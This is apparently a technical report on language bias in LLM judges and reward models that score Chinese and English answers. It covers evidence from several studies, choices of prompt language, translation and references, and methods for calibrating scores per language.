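The intercept $b$ is the shift that remains when the judge is equally consistent in both languages. If $b$ is near zero and $\beta$ is positive for bad answers, the judge's uncertainty is a plausible cause of the shift. For good answers near the top of the scale, $\beta$ should be negative, because an erratic judge can only err downwards there. If the judge is just as consistent in Chinese, or raises the scores of good and bad answers alike, the shift needs another explanation.

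### Whether the two findings conflict

One team found that judges prefer predictable answers, and the other found that answers in hard-to-predict languages score higher. Both can be true because the correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 compares individual pairs of answers, while the 0.81 compares averages for whole languages. Similarly, a teacher may give the best marks in every class to the most fluent essays and still mark the foreign-language class more leniently overall. Within a single language, three of the four reward models gave lower scores to less predictable answers in Chat and Chat-Hard, which agrees with the forced-choice result.

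The teams also used different measures. Perplexity removes most of the effect of token count, while summed NLL includes it. One team studied judges' choices, and the other studied reward models' scores.

It is unclear why Aya-Expanse mostly chose English answers in forced comparisons but gave Chinese answers higher marks when it scored them on their own. Familiarity could explain its choices, and uncertainty could explain its marks. Testing this would require measuring familiarity and uncertainty in the same judge with the same answers, which neither team did.

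### Preference data in Chinese

A reward model also depends on the comparisons it learned from, and good Chinese comparisons are scarce. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier Chinese preference sets, ranging from 3,000 to 344,000 items. Only one set's makers had checked its quality by training a model on it. When Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter chatbot separately on five of the sets, four made its Chinese answers worse, according to GPT-4o's grades.

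In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 13 public preference datasets and measured how well each reward model reproduced people's rankings of Chinese answers.

| Training data | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, users' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Huozi, the best Chinese set | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| UltraFeedback, the best English set | 76.8% | 74.8% |
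| HH-RLHF, Chinese version | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| HH-RLHF, English | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' human-labelled Chinese set | 85.2% | 82.3% |

Training on the best English comparisons improved reward models' accuracy on Chinese more than training on the publicly available Chinese data did, so what the models learn from English evidently carries over. The researchers' own set of 37,618 comparisons improved accuracy much more. However, they labelled it with the same procedure as the test, so part of that gain may come from matching the annotators' habits.

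Both teams also tested existing reward models on Chinese prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on the English RewardBench but about 75% on Wen and colleagues' test and 55.7% on Wu and colleagues' test, where guessing gives 50%. Language can't explain the whole drop, because the same model lost only 4 points in Chat and 10 in Safety when the language of parallel pairs from M-RewardBench changed to Chinese. The two Chinese tests also use different questions and probably harder comparisons.

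In the second test, GPT-4o reached 86.7% and the researchers' own reward model reached 69.7%. Both figures are flattering because GPT-4o had helped score the answers used to make the pairs, and the reward model had trained on other pairs from the same collection.

These results measure accuracy, not the difference in scores between languages, which comparisons within a single language cannot determine. To test whether training data causes that difference, a developer could train two copies of one base model on the same comparisons, one in English and the other in Chinese, then use both to score the same set of answers in each language.

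Existing evidence suggests that training affects the score gap between languages. URM-LLaMA and Skywork-LLaMA share a Llama 3.1 base, but in Chat-Hard the Chinese lead over English is 0.41 standardised units for URM-LLaMA and 1.19 for Skywork-LLaMA. The base model alone can't explain that difference.

### The base model's main language

Zhang and colleagues suspect from their CARB results that the main language of the base model's training data determines the direction of the bias. If so, reward models built on Qwen would favour Chinese, and those built on Llama or Gemma would favour English. The scores from the 23-language study allow a rough test of this.

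| Reward model | Language the hypothesis favours | Language with the higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | Chinese | English |
| URM-LLaMA | English | Chinese |
| Skywork-LLaMA | English | Chinese |
| Skywork-Gemma | English | Chinese |

The hypothesis fails for all four. It also doesn't explain the prompted judges' scores, since Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B both scored Chinese answers higher, by almost the same amount.

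All four reward models give lower scores in the language their base model handles best, but this pattern may be chance. If each model were equally likely to score either language lower, all four would fit the pattern, or all four would fit its opposite, one time in eight. Greater skill in Chinese is also unlikely to explain BTRM-Qwen's low Chinese scores, because the model ranks Chinese answers less accurately than English ones.

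The failure doesn't show whether the base model matters in CARB, where the answer's language differed from the question's. The scores in the table come from questions and answers in the same language, and the base model could matter in one setting but not the other. A fair test would be to train a Qwen base and a Llama base on identical preference data and compare their offsets.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model or a related model. If a test compared Chinese answers written by Qwen with English answers written by Llama, a preference for one model's writing could therefore look like a preference for one language.

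Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers a way to judge how serious an offset is, by comparing it with the effect of a factual error. They took answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and either altered the central cultural fact or made a superficial change, such as translating the answer. The best reward models' scores changed more when the fact was altered, but weaker models' scores changed more after superficial changes. If translating a correct answer changes its score more than adding an error does, language is affecting the score more than content is.

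### Subject matter

Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that when both answers were in the same language, the accuracy gaps between English and other languages were largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics, and smallest in mathematics and engineering. They suggest that technical questions contain more material that stays the same in every language, while the humanities and social sciences depend more on culture.

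The pointwise scores fit the first part of that explanation. Translating a Python function into Chinese changes little except the comments, and the gap between English and Chinese scores was smallest in Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code. Regardless of which language scored higher, the gap for the four judges in the 23-language study averaged 0.13 points in Reasoning and 0.18 to 0.33 points in the other categories.

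The effect of cultural content is harder to isolate. Psychology options are usually wordier than mathematical ones, so translators have more chances to introduce errors. The drop in accuracy also depends on a judge's overall ability in a subject. Suppose that switching to Chinese removes a quarter of a judge's advantage over guessing, where guessing scores 50%. If its accuracy in English is 90% in psychology and 60% in mathematics, it drops to 80% and 57.5%. The drop is four times as large in psychology, even though the judge loses the same proportion of its advantage in both subjects.

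A tester can allow for this by dividing each accuracy gap by the amount by which the judge's English accuracy exceeds chance. If the differences between subjects persist, the tester can compare culturally specific questions with general ones of similar length and difficulty within a single subject, such as questions on Chinese contract law with questions on the basic logic of contracts. A larger gap on the culturally specific questions would support the cultural explanation, while equal gaps would suggest that wording or translation is the cause.

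## Choosing the language in which the judge works

A developer grading Chinese answers to Chinese questions can write the judge's instructions in Chinese or English, translate the questions and answers before grading them, or combine several verdicts. Each choice can change both the scores and the number of mistakes the judge makes.

| Set-up for a Chinese question | What it should fix | What it can break |
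|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions and rubric | Keeps Chinese terms and local standards intact | Some judges follow Chinese instructions less reliably |
| English instructions that name the answer's language | Avoids translating the rubric, and suits judges trained mostly in English | An English rubric may fit Chinese writing badly |
| Everything translated into English | Spares the judge from reading Chinese | The translator can repair, add or hide errors |
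| An English reference answer | Gives the judge facts to check against | English answers may gain from matching its wording |
| Several judgments combined | Evens out random errors and exposes doubtful cases | Costs more, and any shared bias survives |

### Chinese or English instructions

The clearest comparison that includes Chinese comes from *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), a project that trained judges on data in 72 languages. *mR3* tested pairwise judging on M-RewardBench in three set-ups, keeping the question and answers in Chinese and changing only the judge's working language. In the first, the instructions, rubric and reasoning were all in English. In the second, GPT-4.1 translated the instructions and rubric into Chinese, but the judge still reasoned in English. The third made the judge reason in Chinese too, by starting its reasoning with a Chinese sentence saying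 that it would.

The table gives the accuracy for Simplified Chinese. The first five judges are general models, and the last is Qwen3-8B after the mR3 training.

| Judge | English instructions, English reasoning | Chinese instructions, English reasoning | Chinese instructions, Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 86.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.6% | 88.4% | 83.7% |
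| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.4% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.5% | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 88.4% | 88.2% | 87.6% |

For the five general models, Chinese instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, and Chinese reasoning lowered it by another 1.9. If two set-ups gave different verdicts on 8% of the roughly 2,870 pairs, the difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about one point. Only GPT-OSS-20B clearly lost accuracy from the Chinese instructions alone. The evidence that Chinese reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger, especially for Qwen3-14B. Even Qwen3-4B, which looks like an exception, lost 3.9 points in Traditional Chinese between the first set-up and the third.

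These results do not rule out Chinese instructions. The Chinese rubrics were translations of English ones, so the test does not show how a judge would handle a rubric Chinese speakers wrote for Chinese answers. A team that already has such a rubric could lose more by translating it than by keeping it. The third set-up also forced the judges to reason in Chinese, which may work less well than letting them choose the language.

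Training can remove most of the penalty. Qwen3-8B lost 2.8 points between the first set-up and the third, but only 0.7 after the mR3 training. The researchers reported the best of several training checkpoints, which slightly inflates the trained model's scores. Several of the 20 native speakers who checked the project's rubrics and reasoning preferred reasoning in their own language, so a small loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if people have to read the judge's explanations.

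The same researchers ran the three set-ups on MM-Eval. In one of its categories, the judge must spot an answer that mixes languages undesirably, and guessing would score 50%. The five general models scored between 62% and 71% in every set-up, so changing the language of the prompt did not solve that problem. M-Prometheus-14B reached 79%. These figures average all the languages in the category and include no separate result for Chinese.

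### Using the same instructions for every answer

The mR3 results measure accuracy and don't show how the judge prompt language affects the score offset. The 23-language study by Zhou, Resck and colleagues can't show this either, because its instructions changed language along with the answers. An invented judge illustrates the problem:

| Instructions | Score for the English answer | Score for the Chinese answer |
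|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Chinese | 3.4 | 3.4 |

This judge scores the two answers the same as long as the instructions stay the same. If a developer grades the English answer with English instructions and the Chinese answer with Chinese instructions, the Chinese answer appears to lead by 0.2 points. That is about the size of the Chinese lead that Aya, Qwen and Llama showed in the 23-language study. Nobody has shown that the instructions caused those leads, but a developer can avoid the risk by using one set of instructions for all the answers being compared.

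The change of instructions could also have affected M-Prometheus, the only judge in that study that scored bad Chinese answers lower than bad English ones. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge was trained on questions and answers in six languages, including Chinese, but always with the rubric and the rest of the prompt in English. A Chinese rubric was therefore outside the format it had learned, which may have lowered its Chinese scores. Grading the same answers again with English instructions would test this explanation.

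### Why researchers usually write the instructions in English

Researchers often give judges English instructions without testing how well they work for judging. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu used an English prompt that named the language of the answer, citing the better performance of such prompts in MEGA, an earlier multilingual benchmark. MEGA tested how well models perform tasks rather than how well they grade them, and Fu and Liu did not run their own comparison. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives a different reason for using English instructions, which is to keep the prompt consistent and prevent a poor translation from affecting the scores.

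That second reason is sound for any judge, but it supports using a single prompt, which could just as well be in Chinese. Pombal and colleagues also used English by default and did not compare prompt languages during judging. They tried training on translated feedback and report poor results, without giving figures.

The mR3 figures give some direct support for English instructions, at least with models from 2025. Their advantage for Chinese is small enough that a newer judge could easily reverse it.

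### Translating everything into English

Translating the answer into English should help a judge that reads English much better than Chinese, but it can also remove the fault that the judge is supposed to find. Suppose a user asks for a sentence about a disappointing speech, and a model writes 他的演讲差强人意，大家都很失望. The idiom 差强人意 means "just about acceptable", but many people misuse it to mean "disappointing". A translator will probably write "His speech was disappointing, and everyone was let down", which is good English, so the judge can't notice the misused idiom.

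Translation also hides a reply in the wrong language, unnatural mixing of Chinese and English, and a poem with the wrong number of characters per line. In factual answers, the translator may correct a unit out of habit, as in the Everest example.

A simple calculation shows how much damage a developer can tolerate. Let $A_{EN}$ and $A_{ZH}$ be the judge's accuracy on pairs in English and in Chinese. Suppose translation erases the difference between the two answers in a share $f$ of the pairs, so that the judge has to guess, and leaves the rest as easy to judge as ordinary English. Accuracy after translation is $A_{EN} - f(A_{EN}-0.5)$, so translation helps only if

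$$f < \frac{A_{EN}-A_{ZH}}{A_{EN}-0.5}.$$

In the 23-language study, the four judges averaged about 86% in English and 3 points lower in Chinese. Translating the pairs into English would stop helping these judges once it spoiled about 8% of the pairs. The reward models averaged about 94% in English and 8 points lower in Chinese, so their limit is about 18%. Translation could therefore help a reward model with weak Chinese more than it could help a general judge. Both limits are probably too high, because faulty Chinese translations in the benchmark may have caused part of the original gap.

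In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, translating the answers made scoring worse in every language tested except English, which needed no translation. The study covered Spanish, Russian, German and French, but not Chinese. Its reward came from generation probabilities, and the evaluator never read the answer and gave an opinion. The researchers compared how likely a model was to write an answer before and after its training on English preferences. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are those two probabilities and $L$ is the answer's length, then

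$$\text{reward} = \beta\,(\log P_1 - \log P_0) - \alpha L.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for length. An answer scores well if the preference training made the model more likely to write it. The researchers then checked how often GPT-4o also preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair.

| What the model scored | Average agreement, four languages |
|---|---|
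| Question in English, answer in its original language | 65% |
| Question and answer in their original language | 56% |
| Question in English, answer translated into English | 47% |

With 100 pairs per language, the 47% agreement can't be distinguished from guessing. Agreement in English was 71%. The paper suggests that translation may have distorted the answers.

However, the test was somewhat unfair to translation. The researchers selected the pairs by taking the answers that the first method in the table scored highest and lowest, which favoured that method. The reward also depends on the exact wording, which translation replaces completely. A prompted judge that assesses meaning would probably be affected less. The result is a good reason to distrust translation with this kind of reward, but it is weak evidence about how a general judge would score Chinese answers translated into English.

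The first row suggests an alternative that takes less work, translating only the question. The researchers began the English question with a sentence asking for a reply in the target language, so the answer still matched the request. This might also work for Chinese, but it needs a separate test.

If only some of the competing answers need translating, the judge would compare an original English answer with a translated Chinese one, and any bonus for translated wording would go to the Chinese side. Zhang and colleagues found in their translationese study that this bonus was minimal in languages with plentiful training data, so it is a smaller concern than errors lost in translation.

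### Giving the judge an English reference answer

A reference answer can help a judge that reads Chinese well but doesn't know the subject. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024) trained a judge called Hercule to use one. Hercule takes a question and answer in another language, along with grading criteria and a reference answer in English, then writes feedback in English and gives a score from 1 to 5. It covers German, French, Bengali, Telugu, Urdu and Hindi, so it provides no evidence about a judge trained this way for Chinese.

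An English reference answer can favour English answers, which may repeat whole phrases from it, while equally good Chinese answers can match only its meaning. If the judge rewards shared wording, the English answer scores higher. A tester can measure this by translating the reference into Chinese and grading both answers again. If the score gap shifts towards the Chinese answer, the language of the reference affects the scores.

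References first written in English can also be wrong for Chinese users. If a Chinese user asks for the minimum age for marriage, the correct answer is normally 22 for men and 20 for women. A reference written for British readers would give 18, and a judge that relied on it would reject the correct answer. References are therefore safest for questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics and most of science.

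### Combining several judgments

A developer can grade the same answer with Chinese and English instructions and average the scores. The average has less random error than either score, but its offset is the average of the two offsets, which cancel only if they have opposite signs. If the offset is −0.3 with Chinese instructions and −0.1 with English ones, the average has an offset of −0.2, which is worse than using English alone.

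Fu and Liu tested a different kind of ensemble, a majority vote of three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B), all with English instructions. They compared the vote with whichever of the three was least consistent across languages, to represent a developer who unknowingly picks the worst model. The vote was more consistent than that model in most of the ten tests.

A comparison with the other models is less favourable. The table shows the published kappa values, which measure agreement between languages, averaged over the ten tests.

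| Judge | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.16 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.24 |
| Majority vote of all three | 0.24 |

Qwen alone was as consistent as the vote, at about a third of the cost. Voting is a safeguard for developers who can't test the models first, but those who can are better off finding the best one. These results are averages over many languages, so they don't show how well the vote worked for Chinese.

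Disagreement between the English and Chinese judgments may be more useful than their average. In Yin's experiment, 12.7% of verdicts changed when the whole comparison was switched from English to Chinese. A developer could run the judge on each pair in both languages and send the disagreements to a Chinese-speaking reviewer. At that rate, the reviewer would check about one pair in eight. This would catch mistakes that the judge makes in only one language, but not those it makes in both.

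### Why telling the judge to ignore language is not enough

Both side-by-side studies told their judges to disregard language. Most of the judges that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested still tended to favour English, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still leaned towards Chinese in Yin's tie probes. The instruction may have helped, but it did not remove these effects.

An instruction can stop a judge from treating English as a sign of quality if the judge was applying that as a rule. It can't help a judge detect errors that it misses because its Chinese is weak. It is also unlikely to remove a preference for familiar wording, because that preference affects how the model processes the text before it applies any rule.

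The instruction can also do harm in ordinary use, where a reply in the wrong language deserves a lower score. A more precise rule works better in that case. The prompt can specify the expected language, the penalty for using another, and any exceptions, such as technical terms, and tell the judge not to let language affect the rest of the score. A tester can then run the judge with and without the rule on the same parallel answers to see whether the scores change.

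### Training the judge to write its criteria first

Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, trained judges to reason differently. Their method, Think-as-Locals, teaches a judge to write down what would make an answer good in the culture concerned before it compares two answers. The training uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, with two rewards. The first is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The second depends on whether the written criteria make the correct verdict more probable than it would be if the judge answered immediately, so criteria that merely sound sensible earn nothing.

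The researchers tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench and CARB. Their main results table averages scores across the three languages, so it has no separate figure for Chinese.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, a rival method, trained on comparable data | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Think-as-Locals, 7B | 80.4% | 78.8% |
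| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 86.0% | 71.4% |
| Think-as-Locals, 32B | 89.5% | 84.3% |

The 7B judge gained 16.2 points on CARB, and the rival method gained 12.9 from comparable data. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the data and from training the judge to reason, and perhaps 3 points came from the special reward for criteria.

The more relevant test for language bias is how much the judge reacts to a translated answer, so Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of factual and superficial changes on the trained judge. After training, the factual change mattered more and the superficial changes, including translation, mattered less, especially when the judge wrote its criteria first. They show this in a chart but give no figures in the text.

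The test of Think-as-Locals measured the probability that the model would write the answer, not the score or verdict it gave. It also didn't record whether Chinese or English answers benefited. Think-as-Locals therefore looks promising as a way to make judges focus on content, but it hasn't been shown to reduce the score offset between Chinese and English.

### Testing the set-ups against Chinese-speaking raters

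No set-up is best for every judge, so a developer has to compare them. For example, *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, tested judge prompts in Portuguese and English, along with different examples and judge models, to find the combination that agreed best with human experts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends checking a judge's performance in each language where it will be used and reporting the statistical uncertainty for each.

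For Chinese, two or three set-ups are enough to start with. A sensible first choice is to give the judge English instructions that name Chinese as the expected language and let it reason in whatever language it normally uses. The second should use Chinese instructions, preferably written by Chinese speakers. A third set-up that uses translation is worth adding if the judge is much less accurate in Chinese than in English.

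Every set-up should grade the same parallel answers, both good and bad. Chinese-speaking raters should decide which answer in each pair is better, and they must read the original Chinese, since a translation would hide the same faults from them as from the judge. Comparison with human raters also helps show whether the judge is too lenient in general. Fu and Liu cite work by Hada and colleagues, who found that language-model evaluators tend to give higher scores than people do in multilingual settings.

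The invented results below show why the offset can't decide the matter alone.

| Set-up | Offset, good answers | Offset, bad answers | Agreement with Chinese-speaking raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | −0.1 | −0.4 | 85% |
| English instructions naming Chinese | −0.1 | −0.2 | 86% |
| Everything translated into English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78% |

Translation has the smallest offset, and would even if the judge graded badly, because the judge is given nearly the same English text twice. The second set-up is the best choice here because it has a smaller offset than the first and agrees with the raters just as often.

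When a test set was written in English and then translated into Chinese, translating the Chinese answers back mostly restores the originals, which makes translation look even better. At least half the items should therefore be ones originally written in Chinese.

The developer should decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a smaller offset. If two set-ups give different verdicts on 12% of 400 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. A test of that size can detect the 8-point loss from translation in the table, but it can't distinguish 85% accuracy from 86%. After choosing a set-up, the developer should measure its offset and accuracy again on new items, because part of its lead may be due to luck.

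## Calibrating scores for each language

Even in the best set-up, a judge may score equally good Chinese and English answers differently. *Per-language calibration* adjusts the scores or pass marks separately for each language, without changing the judge, so that equally good answers get equal treatment. The simplest version needs only a set of parallel answers and a subtraction.

### Subtracting each language's deviation

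The developer first scores the parallel answers and calculates the mean $\mu_\ell$ for each language $\ell$ and the overall mean $\mu$. The difference between them, $b_\ell$, is that language's deviation. The developer then subtracts it from every new score $s$ in that language and applies one pass mark $T$ to the results:

$$b_\ell = \mu_\ell - \mu, \qquad s' = s - b_\ell, \qquad \text{pass if } s' \ge T$$

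Suppose the parallel answers average 3.2 in English and 2.8 in Chinese, and both the overall mean and the pass mark are 3.0. English then deviates from the overall mean by +0.2 and Chinese by −0.2.

| New answer | Raw score | Result before | Corrected score | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.9 | Fail | 3.1 | Pass |
| English | 3.1 | Pass | 2.9 | Fail |

The condition $s - b_\ell \ge T$ is the same as $s \ge T + b_\ell$, so the developer could leave the scores unchanged and get identical results by setting a pass mark of 3.2 for English and 2.8 for Chinese. Separate pass marks are already used to filter training data. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026), for example, converts quality scores for translated sentences into a different threshold for each translation direction. The advantage of correcting the scores is that a leaderboard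 can also average them.

Mixed-language answers have no clear category. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (2024) found that automatic language identification often mislabels them, so they may be graded against the wrong language's pass mark.

Separate pass marks for each language can overcorrect when a judge gives only whole grades. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and the deviations are +0.1 for Chinese and −0.1 for English, which gives pass marks of 4.1 and 3.9. An English answer still passes with a 4, but a Chinese answer now needs a 5, so a correction of 0.2 points becomes a penalty of a whole grade. Averaging several gradings of each answer avoids most of this problem because it produces scores between the whole grades.

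### The test on four reward models

Zhou, Resck and colleagues tried the subtraction on the four reward models from their 23-language study. They calculated the deviations separately for each model and category and set the pass mark at the median score. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates among the 23 languages, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Gap before | Gap after |
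|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |
| Average | 33.4 points | 11.6 points |

The correction clearly helped, but the researchers estimated the deviations from the same answers they used for the test, so the gap would probably be larger on new answers. They also report that the correction removed all the variation between the languages' average scores, but subtracting each language's deviation from its own answers always does this. The test doesn't show how much the gap between English and Chinese narrowed, and it covered only rejected answers.

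Correcting the scores can also equalise acceptance rates at a level that lets too many bad answers through. In Safety, Skywork-LLaMA accepted only 23% of the rejected English answers because it scored English low. The correction raises those scores, so roughly half of the rejected answers would pass. A developer should therefore choose a new pass mark after correcting the scores. A service that handles only Chinese and English should also calculate the overall mean from those two languages alone.

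Using a separate deviation for each category also matters. BTRM-Qwen scores English higher by 0.36 standardised units on average, but in Reasoning it scores Chinese higher by 0.10, so a single correction for all categories would increase that Chinese lead to 0.46. Deviations are also specific to the evaluator and its prompt, so a developer who changes either has to measure them again.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

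Some of the remaining differences depend on the item. After subtracting each language's mean score, the researchers divided the remaining variance into two parts. On average, 81.2% came from items that scored high or low in every language, and 18.8% came from items that scored higher in some languages than in others. The second share ranged from 10.8% for BTRM-Qwen to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes *differential item functioning*, a term from educational testing for when an item behaves differently for two groups for reasons unrelated to the ability it should measure. For instance, an evaluator might misread an idiom in Chinese but understand its English translation. Subtracting the same number from every Chinese score can't correct an error that affects only some answers.

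These differences between items may explain most of the 11.6-point gap, because the test used only 100 answers per language in each category, too few for the differences to cancel out. If scores follow a bell curve, such differences would leave a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages with the same long-run acceptance rate. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence that any language still has a lasting advantage, although individual answers can be scored unfairly.

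The spread of scores also differs between languages and is widest for English. This matters little when the pass mark is near the average, because about half the scores lie above the average whatever their spread. It matters more when the pass mark is well above it. If the two languages had the same mean after correction, with standard deviations of 5.92 for English and 5.1 for Chinese, a pass mark 10 points above the mean would accept 4.6% of English answers and 2.5% of Chinese ones. Zhou, Resck and colleagues used the median as the pass mark in their test, so they would largely have missed this effect.

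### Standardising by mean and spread

Standardising corrects the spread as well as the mean. To put Chinese scores on the English scale, the developer calculates

$$s' = \mu_{\text{EN}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{EN}}}{\sigma_{\text{ZH}}}\,(s - \mu_{\text{ZH}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for the parallel answers. A Chinese score one standard deviation above the Chinese mean becomes an English score one standard deviation above the English mean.

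The invented judge from earlier that squeezes Chinese scores towards the middle shows why this can be necessary.

| | English | Chinese, raw | Chinese, minus the 0.4-point lead of bad answers | Chinese, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Bad answer | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Calibrating this judge on bad answers alone would increase the good Chinese answer's disadvantage from 0.6 points to a full point. Standardising corrects both answers' scores, as long as the calibration set contains good and bad answers.

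The method assumes that the two sets of scores have the same shape once their means and spreads match, and that the spreads differ because of how the evaluator uses the scale. If English scores vary more only because they are noisier, stretching the Chinese scores to match would exaggerate small differences between Chinese answers.

### Matching quantiles

Quantile matching does not assume that the Chinese and English score distributions have the same shape. The developer finds a Chinese score's percentile among the Chinese calibration scores and replaces the score with the English calibration score at the same percentile. If 3.9 is higher than 80% of the Chinese scores and 4.2 is higher than 80% of the English ones, a Chinese score of 3.9 becomes 4.2.

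Matching scores by rank corrects distortions that vary across the scale, such as when a judge is generous only to middling Chinese answers. It still requires the two calibration sets to match in quality from their worst answers to their best. It works poorly with whole-number scores, because hundreds of answers can have the same score and so the same rank.

### Published tests of the two methods

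The closest tests are of translation evaluators. *XQ-MEval* (2026) covers translations from English into nine languages, including Chinese. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert serious errors into good translations, had native speakers check the errors, and combined them to make versions with zero to five errors. This let them compare scores for translations of equal quality in different languages.

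The scores of COMET, a model trained to rate translations, differed more between languages as the number of errors rose. The variation between languages was 2.5% of the average score with one error and 7.6% with five. A constant correction can't remove this kind of distortion.

The researchers then standardised the scores and used them to rank ten artificial translation systems of known quality. COMET's agreement with the correct ranking rose from 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For individual translations, it rose from 0.42 to 0.48. These gains may be slightly optimistic, since the means and spreads were calculated from the same pool of translations that the systems came from.

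Salvin and Hingmire (2026) compared all three corrections in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*. They used COMET to score human-rated translations into five Indian languages, each in its native script and again in Latin letters. They fitted each correction on half the data and tested it on the other half. The table shows the average gap between the two scripts' scores in COMET points, followed by the correlation between human ratings and the scores for text in Latin letters.

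| Correction | Gap between scripts | Correlation, all languages together | Correlation, average within a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | 0.160 | 0.310 |
| Subtraction | 0.61 | 0.280 | 0.310 |
| Standardising | 0.63 | 0.301 | 0.310 |
| Quantile matching | 0.61 | 0.298 | 0.310 |

Subtraction achieved most of the improvement, standardising added a little, and quantile matching did no better than standardising. The last column never changes because all three corrections keep scores within a language in the same order. Calibration therefore can't close an accuracy gap, since a reward model that ranks a bad Chinese answer above a good one will still do so afterwards.

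The Marathi results show the danger of checking only the average. Changing the script raised Marathi scores by 1.0 point on average, but it raised scores for the worst translations by 2.6 points and lowered scores for those with the mildest errors by 3.7. Subtracting the average change would have left both distortions largely in place.

Mahmood and colleagues tried standardising and quantile matching on general judges to make the ranking of judges, from highest-scoring to lowest, more consistent across languages. Standardising lowered the agreement between languages from 0.650 to 0.220, and quantile matching lowered it to −0.097. Both methods probably erased the differences between the judges' average scores, which the ranking depends on. The results don't show whether either method would treat Chinese and English answers more equally.

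For now, subtraction is the best starting point. If the offsets for good and bad answers clearly differ on new parallel items, standardising is worth trying. Quantile matching is harder to justify because it needs more data and did not outperform standardising in the direct comparison.

### How much data calibration needs

Subtraction needs the least data, because it depends only on the offset, which a few hundred parallel pairs measure well.

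Spreads are harder to estimate. If the scores for the two versions of an answer have a correlation of 0.65, 100 pairs give the ratio of the spreads to within about 15%, and 400 pairs to within 7% or 8%. In the reward-model study, the English spread was 10% to 21% wider than the Chinese one, so 100 pairs could easily be too few to detect such a difference.

Salvin and Hingmire recommend a few hundred items per group for quantile matching. A strict filter may need more, because a set of 200 calibration answers has only ten in the top 5%, and those ten determine the correction for the best answers.

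Developers can also set pass marks from human labels, without parallel answers. People label a sample of answers in each language as acceptable or not, and the developer chooses marks that keep the share of bad answers among the accepted ones below the same limit in every language. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, using three systems that classify users' requests in 51 language versions, including Chinese. Each system handled a request automatically if its confidence exceeded a threshold, with a target error rate of at most 5% among those requests.

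Thresholds fitted directly to the labels missed the target on new requests about half the time, because they left no margin for error. The researchers then used a statistical test to find thresholds that would meet the target with 90% confidence. With 83 labels per language, the test almost never found one. With 300, it found one in 63% and 55% of attempts on two of the systems, but only 11% on the third.

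Even with a separate threshold for each language, fitted to the same error target, the systems handled a share of English requests 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average for the other languages. The gap may be smaller for Chinese. In a smaller run with only 67 test items per language, one system with separate thresholds handled 72% of requests in both English and Simplified Chinese. These systems measured confidence in a classification rather than the quality of an answer, so the label counts are only a rough guide for judges.

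### Calibrating on ordinary answers

The most serious mistake is to calculate the language means from ordinary answers instead of parallel ones. Ordinary answers may differ in quality between languages, and the correction then treats that difference as bias.

Suppose a chatbot writes better in English than in Chinese. Its English answers deserve an average of 3.4 and its Chinese answers 3.0, and the judge scores every answer exactly as it deserves. The overall mean is 3.2, so the correction subtracts 0.2 from English scores and adds 0.2 to Chinese ones. With a pass mark of 3.2, the results are:

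| Answer | Deserved score | Score after correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.3 | 3.1 | Fail |
| Chinese | 3.1 | 3.3 | Pass |

The worse answer passes while the better one fails. The judge had no bias, but the calibration gave Chinese answers a 0.4-point advantage. The corrected averages are equal, so a developer who checks only those will think the calibration worked.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the judge scores Chinese answers 0.4 points too high, the two ordinary averages are both 3.4. The developer sees no difference and does not correct the bias.

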